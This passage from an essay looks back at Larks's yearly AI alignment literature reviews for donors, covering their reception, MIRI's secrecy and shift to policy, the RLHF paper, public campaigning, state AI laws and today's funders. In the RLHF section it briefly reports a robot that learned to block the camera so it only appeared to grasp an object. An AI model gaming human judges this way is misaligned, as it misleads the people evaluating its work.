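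When GCRI set out to raise $1.5m, it quoted the review's remark about its "shockingly low" budget, without naming Larks. GCRI's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018-2019 updates* gives its 2018 budget as about $140,000, some $23,000 more than it spent in 2017. Donations from a few readers of the review could easily account for the increase, but GCRI did not say where the money came from. It later received a single donation of $250,000, more than twice its 2017 spending, and did not publish the donor's name or reasons.

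The best candidate for a donor who followed Larks is Adam Gleave, who won the 2017 donor lottery. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and the winner recommends where the whole pool should go. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to the amount they put in. *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018) explained his recommendations to other donors. The recommended groups included GCRI and AI Impacts, two of the three that Larks had supported.

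Gleave had different reasons, though. Larks had admired how much GCRI produced, while Gleave was impressed by its work on nuclear war and advised it to publish less and aim for higher quality. Gleave also liked AI Impacts' work but doubted that the group could grow. The overlap could easily be a coincidence, since few groups in the field were both small and short of money. No donation to the charities can be traced to the review except Larks's own.

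### The later editions

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) awarded the review's 2018 edition first place and $999 in the December 2018 EA Forum Prize, which rewarded posts that inform readers as well as trying to persuade them. LessWrong users later voted it one of the top ten posts about AI from 2018.

The blogger Scott Alexander recommended the next edition in Slate Star Codex's *A Maximally Lazy Guide To Giving To Charity In 2019* (2019). Alexander sent the laziest readers to managed funds and those with slightly more energy to evaluators, including GiveWell, Animal Charity Evaluators and Larks. For readers who wanted only Larks's verdict, Alexander explained how to find and decode it, and for those too lazy to do that, Alexander linked directly to the donation page of Larks's first choice. The link defeated the purpose of the cipher, since people could give without reading the review.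 Alexander warned that the guide relied on evaluations by people Alexander mostly trusted but had not fully checked.

One of Alexander's readers disagreed with the review and gave to FRI. Larks had by then covered FRI, as its researcher had asked in 2017, but had called its focus on suffering "quite misguided". The reader complained that Larks hadn't explained why.

Alex Flint, who had helped check a draft of the 2017 review, wrote a longer response to the 2020 edition. In *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, Flint called summarising a year of research heroic and drawing conclusions from it harder still, but strongly disagreed with Larks about how the field would succeed. Larks's model was a flywheel in which researchers find and solve interesting problems and their success attracts more researchers, who repeat the cycle. Flint thought that such growth usually makes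 important work harder, as it does in large companies and large bodies of computer code, because most people can't ignore the mess accumulating around them.

A commenter replied that the mess is easier to ignore than Flint supposed, and mentioned someone at MIRI who hardly read other people's work. The commenter thought the pressure to publish constantly was the main obstacle to deep work for academics. Flint then narrowed the complaint to growth through incentives such as prestige, and was happy to help anyone who sincerely wanted to join. The commenter's point also counts against Larks's method, since a donor who credits only finished papers adds to the pressure to publish.

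Flint also worried about how anyone could tell which papers were worth funding. Flint most wanted to fund research with "depth", meaning technical work that advances the understanding of how to build beneficial AI, but had no idea how to recognise it quickly. Flint thought Larks was right to read the papers and form a judgement instead of counting them. But the conclusions depended on that judgement, and Flint doubted that even several years' hindsight would show which research from 2012 or 2018 had made a real difference.

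## How have its judgements fared since 2017?

### MIRI goes quiet, then public

Larks's warning that outsiders might no longer be able to see MIRI's work came true within a year. In November 2018, MIRI announced in *2018 update: our new research directions* that it would keep most of its results private unless staff explicitly decided to release them.

MIRI gave several reasons. Writing for outsiders took time away from research. A better understanding of how to aim an AI might also help someone build a more powerful one, and researchers who worried about this had noticed themselves avoiding whole lines of thought. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. MIRI also doubted that outsiders were missing much, and compared its unfinished ideas to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electromagnetism, which James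 Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations.

MIRI also listed the policy's drawbacks, including that donors would find it harder to know whether its work deserved support. These drawbacks had kept it from adopting the policy years earlier. It could accept them now partly because money had become less scarce.

A month later, Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, apart from a few pieces that mostly explained earlier ideas, and found this "very awkward". Larks accepted that some research might have to be secret, and didn't want charities to release dangerous ideas to win donations. But a group that publishes nothing may have failed to produce anything, may enjoy believing it has exciting secrets, or may be hiding something bad. Funding secret work on trust will attract charlatans, but refusing to fund it will push honest researchers to reveal things they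 shouldn't.

The policy made a year without publications less informative to donors, as an invented example shows. Suppose a donor thinks a group is equally likely to be doing well or badly, and that groups publish something in 90 per cent of years if they are doing well and 20 per cent if they are doing badly. A year without publications then lowers the chance that this group is doing well from 50 per cent to about 11 per cent. If the group keeps everything secret either way, the donor learns nothing from such a year, and the chance stays at 50 per cent.

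Larks considered how donors could trust an organisation that kept its research secret. They could rely on researchers of impeccable character, but Larks didn't think that described MIRI, or many other organisations. Large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to small ones, but MIRI hadn't told Larks of any such arrangement. Employees might also leak evidence of wrongdoing without leaking the dangerous ideas.

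At the end of 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed. An employee later wrote that another big push, in 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". So the most ordinary of Larks's explanations was close to the truth. MIRI admitted the failure publicly, which a charlatan would have had little reason to do, but a donor in 2018 could not have foreseen the failure or the admission.

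MIRI had enough money despite its secrecy. It spent between $5.4m and $7.7m a year from 2019 to 2024 and ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists total contributions of about $15.9m from Open Philanthropy, $5.4m from Vitalik Buterin and $3.4m from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder of work on existential risk. Small donors, for whom Larks was writing, had become much less important to MIRI.

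MIRI's chief executive, Bourgon (2024), later wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that policy and communications would probably take priority over MIRI's research. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI made this change because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend) in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

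MIRI's main project in 2025 was a bestselling book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, about seven people worked on communications, while another team drafted an international agreement to halt the AI race. MIRI still supported "a small amount" of technical alignment research. It expected to spend about $7.1m in 2025 and $8m in 2026. Since then, MIRI has published memos for policymakers and started a news channel, AI StopWatch.

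MIRI is now far more visible, but outsiders still find it hard to judge. When a reader asked for a list of its recent outputs and the cost of each, an employee replied that MIRI wanted the freedom to try unusual things with a small chance of success, and that donors who wanted to buy a known product should give it less. MIRI also now does little of the hard-to-replace mathematics that was Larks's main argument for funding it in 2017.

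### The other five organisations

FHI closed in April 2024 after difficulties with Oxford, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money. Its papers had shown no sign of these problems. Larks reported the fundraising ban in the 2021 edition without knowing the reason for it, and warned that the lack of explanation made FHI very hard to assess.

CSER continued after its grants ended in 2019 and is now part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. CHAI is still at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. GCRI has stayed small, and Seth Baum still runs it. AI Impacts has repeated its survey of AI researchers on a larger scale, with 2,778 taking part in 2023.

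### The paper Larks liked best

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, tackled a problem that arises whenever people want behaviour they can recognise but can't define. A person watches two clips of a program's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to score behaviour so that its scores predict these choices. If it gives clip A a total of R₁ and clip B a total of R₂, its predicted probability that the person prefers A is

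e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If clip A's total is 2 and clip B's is 1, the reward model predicts a 73 per cent chance that the person will pick A. If the person picks B, training adjusts the model to score B higher and A lower. Meanwhile, the first program learns by trial and error to earn high scores, and the person compares new clips of what it does. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

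OpenAI then applied the method to language models. In its 2022 work on InstructGPT, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in nearly the same way. Developers have since added other sources of reward, such as judgements by other AI models and automatic checks of mathematics and code, but training models on choices between two answers is still standard.

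Larks chose well with Christiano's paper, since few papers from 2017 have had more practical influence. But it may not have made the world safer, and Larks gave a reason for doubt in the same part of the review. Larks gave little credit there to "local" safety work, meaning work that makes present systems behave better without addressing the big problems, because it "probably accelerates unsafe human-level AI". Larks didn't apply this objection to Christiano's paper, probably because it was a step in a larger plan where people train one AI and then use it to help train the next.

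The worry fits the paper rather well, though. Training on preferences turned a text predictor into a product that millions wanted, and ChatGPT's success drew enormous investment into building stronger models. The method also rewards whatever looks good to the person judging. In one of OpenAI's early experiments, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

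Christiano answered such criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the method's usual name.) He argued that the method mattered less to companies' profits than critics supposed, because simpler techniques, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He also argued that researchers would struggle with the harder alignment problems until they had basic solutions. If Christiano is right about the simpler techniques, the paper did less to speed up AI, but it also did less to make present models well behaved. Larks's replaceability test also reduces both credit and blame, since inventors deserve little of either for a method that somebody else would soon have found.

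### Campaigning to the public

Larks also thought that policy outreach to the general public was "probably negative in expectation". Larks reasoned that officials consult outside experts and lobbyists when they make policy on technical subjects where voters have no strong views. No useful law would therefore pass until leading AI researchers, at places such as Google, Carnegie Mellon and Baidu, agreed that it was needed. Larks repeated this argument in the 2018 edition.

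Larks thought campaigning before then would make agreement less likely. Researchers would see the campaigners as ignorant opponents of technology, like people who oppose genetically modified food, and the subject would become polarised, as climate change had. If researchers came to see safety law as a burden to get around, they would be harder to persuade to take extra care voluntarily, and the law might not work anyway. Larks could think of only one field whose scientists were fairly content with strict safety rules: nuclear power, where many of the people who first raised the alarm had been scientists.

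California's experience supports the idea that experts come first. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophes. Prominent researchers publicly disagreed about it, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in favour and Fei-Fei Li against, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked a group of experts co-led by Li to write a report. In 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law that drew on their work. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

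But the experts never reached a consensus. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. About half or more therefore put the risk lower. States kept legislating anyway. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, reports that from January 2027 New York will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with what Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of such developers, starting in 2028. If any of these laws is useful, Larks overestimated how much expert agreement lawmakers need.

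The US midterm elections of November 2026 are better evidence about the public itself. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (WilmerHale, 2026) reports that candidates of both parties campaigned on AI, but they talked about lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly, groups in favour of safety rules did well, and strong legislation became much more likely.

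Larks was right that there would be camps, since both sides now pay for election campaigns. But the camps don't follow party lines, as those over climate change largely do. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), an anniversary post named after the book, lists admirers from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon. The industry isn't united either. In *AI #197* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz passes on reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, was as uncooperative before Congress as he could be without open defiance. The same post mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had just published a five-part plan for AI legislation. Amodei is an AI researcher who co-wrote the preferences paper, so not every expert has come to resent the idea of safety law.

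It is hard to say how much of this the campaigners caused. MIRI reports that members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but considers it too early to assess the book's effect with confidence. Bourgon credited ChatGPT, among other developments, with making people readier to discuss extinction. If that is right, Larks's favourite paper, through its contribution to ChatGPT, did more for public outreach than most outreach work. In September 2026, world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. Writing for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but wanted practical solutions to follow.

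Some people still share Larks's view. When MIRI announced its change of course, one commenter predicted that it would gain little political influence and would discourage people from doing technical research. Most other commenters were pleased with the change.

The backlash Larks feared has not been bad enough to stop legislation, but recent events don't quite test the 2017 warning, which was against campaigning before experts were persuaded. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and MIRI's book came out more than two years later. The same campaign in 2017, with few famous researchers behind it, might well have gone as badly as Larks expected.

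Advice to donors now differs greatly from Larks's position. *Stop donating to AI safety research* urges them to give to political advocacy instead, even if they lose a tax deduction, because the research is already well funded and ordinary US charities face strict limits on lobbying. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, calls grassroots campaigning arguably the most underfunded area in AI safety. Gates founded a campaign group, so this isn't a neutral opinion.

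### Why Larks stopped

Larks ended the series on 30 August 2022, after six yearly editions. In *Larks's Quick takes*, Larks (2022) explained that the review took a lot of time and that Larks was busy. Larks also had many conflicts of interest by then. In the 2021 edition, Larks had told readers to assume a possible conflict over every organisation, because an obligation to others prevented Larks from disclosing them all.

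The third reason was that large donors, such as Open Philanthropy and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had left little for a small donor to add. Larks described three cases. If large donors already support a large organisation, a small gift mostly lets them give that much less, so it hardly matters which of these organisations the small donor picks. If they have turned a large organisation down, a small donor who disagrees is probably wrong. If they haven't heard of an organisation because it is small, Larks probably couldn't help either.

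Two readers tried to change Larks's mind. Nuño Sempere suggested hiring a research assistant, because so few people investigated the whole field in depth, and thought the review could now do good by changing the large funders' minds. Ozzie Gooen thought the reviews might be more valuable than ever because they could inform so many more decisions, but acknowledged that Larks's time had become more valuable too.

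Less than three months later, FTX went bankrupt, which removed one of the two funders in Larks's example. Larks had written in 2017 that the field's health shouldn't depend on one person.

Larks's three cases also omit the one where a large funder knows about a group and thinks well of it but cannot fund it, either for legal reasons or because the money has run out. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) describes a shortage of money. As an adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Mowshowitz struggled to find worthy applications in 2021. By 2025 there were more good ones than ever, and many had grown beyond what the fund could support.

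### Who pays now

The field has more funders than in 2017. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is still one of the largest, and gave $36m to Redwood Research (Stan 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the OpenAI Foundation and employees of AI companies also give.

Much more money may follow. Stan estimated the next wave at $40bn a year, depending on two stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since listed its shares. The company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their stakes, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Some of that money may go to causes other than AI safety.

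The wealth of these many donors depends on the same few companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects this is true even of Jaan Tallinn, who pays for much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor. Chen asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One commenter got an estimate of 10 per cent from an AI model and would have guessed higher. Ten funders who each faced a 10 per cent chance of ruin would almost never all fail together if their fortunes were unrelated, but would do so one time in ten if they all held the same shares. Another commenter wondered whether losing these funders would matter much, since money for AI safety might be far less useful if AI had stalled.

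An organisation can also still depend heavily on one donor. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8m from about 350 donors, $1.6m in matching money, $2.9m from one anonymous donor and $10m from Moskovitz. Moskovitz supplied about 61 per cent of the total, and the 350 donors about 11 per cent.

### Who compares the charities now

Mowshowitz's yearly post came closest to replacing Larks's, because it described many organisations for donors to choose among. It shares the weakness of relying on one busy person. On 1 December 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *Giving Tuesday* (2026) that there had been no time to update the post that season, and directed donors to a few top choices and to Lightcone Commons, a platform from the team that runs LessWrong. Evaluators on the platform vet applications, and several funders can split the cost of a grant.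 It has completed its first round, and Mowshowitz is one of its advisers.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) tries to estimate something closer to the marginal figure that Larks wanted but couldn't calculate. It takes 18 public funding proposals and picks an outcome for each. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI models, the outcome is that a leading AI company or a government institute documents using them in an official evaluation. It then forecasts the outcome if the donor gives nothing, part of the funding goal or all of it. If a $100,000 gift raised the forecast from 30 to 36 per cent, for example, its estimated effect would be six percentage points. The method leaves out groups whose work has no suitable outcome, such as those that raise public awareness, and it doesn't settle whether one group's outcome is worth more than another's.

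Other guides are narrower. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* sets out one donor's reasoning, including a tentative preference for pausing AI. Gates's list of grassroots groups consists mostly of the groups' own summaries, which nobody has independently checked. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, last updated in summer 2026, grades AI companies. The yearly *Shallow review of technical AI safety* covers the research itself, but it sorts hundreds of papers by research agenda, so donors still have to work out for themselves what a particular charity produced with its money.
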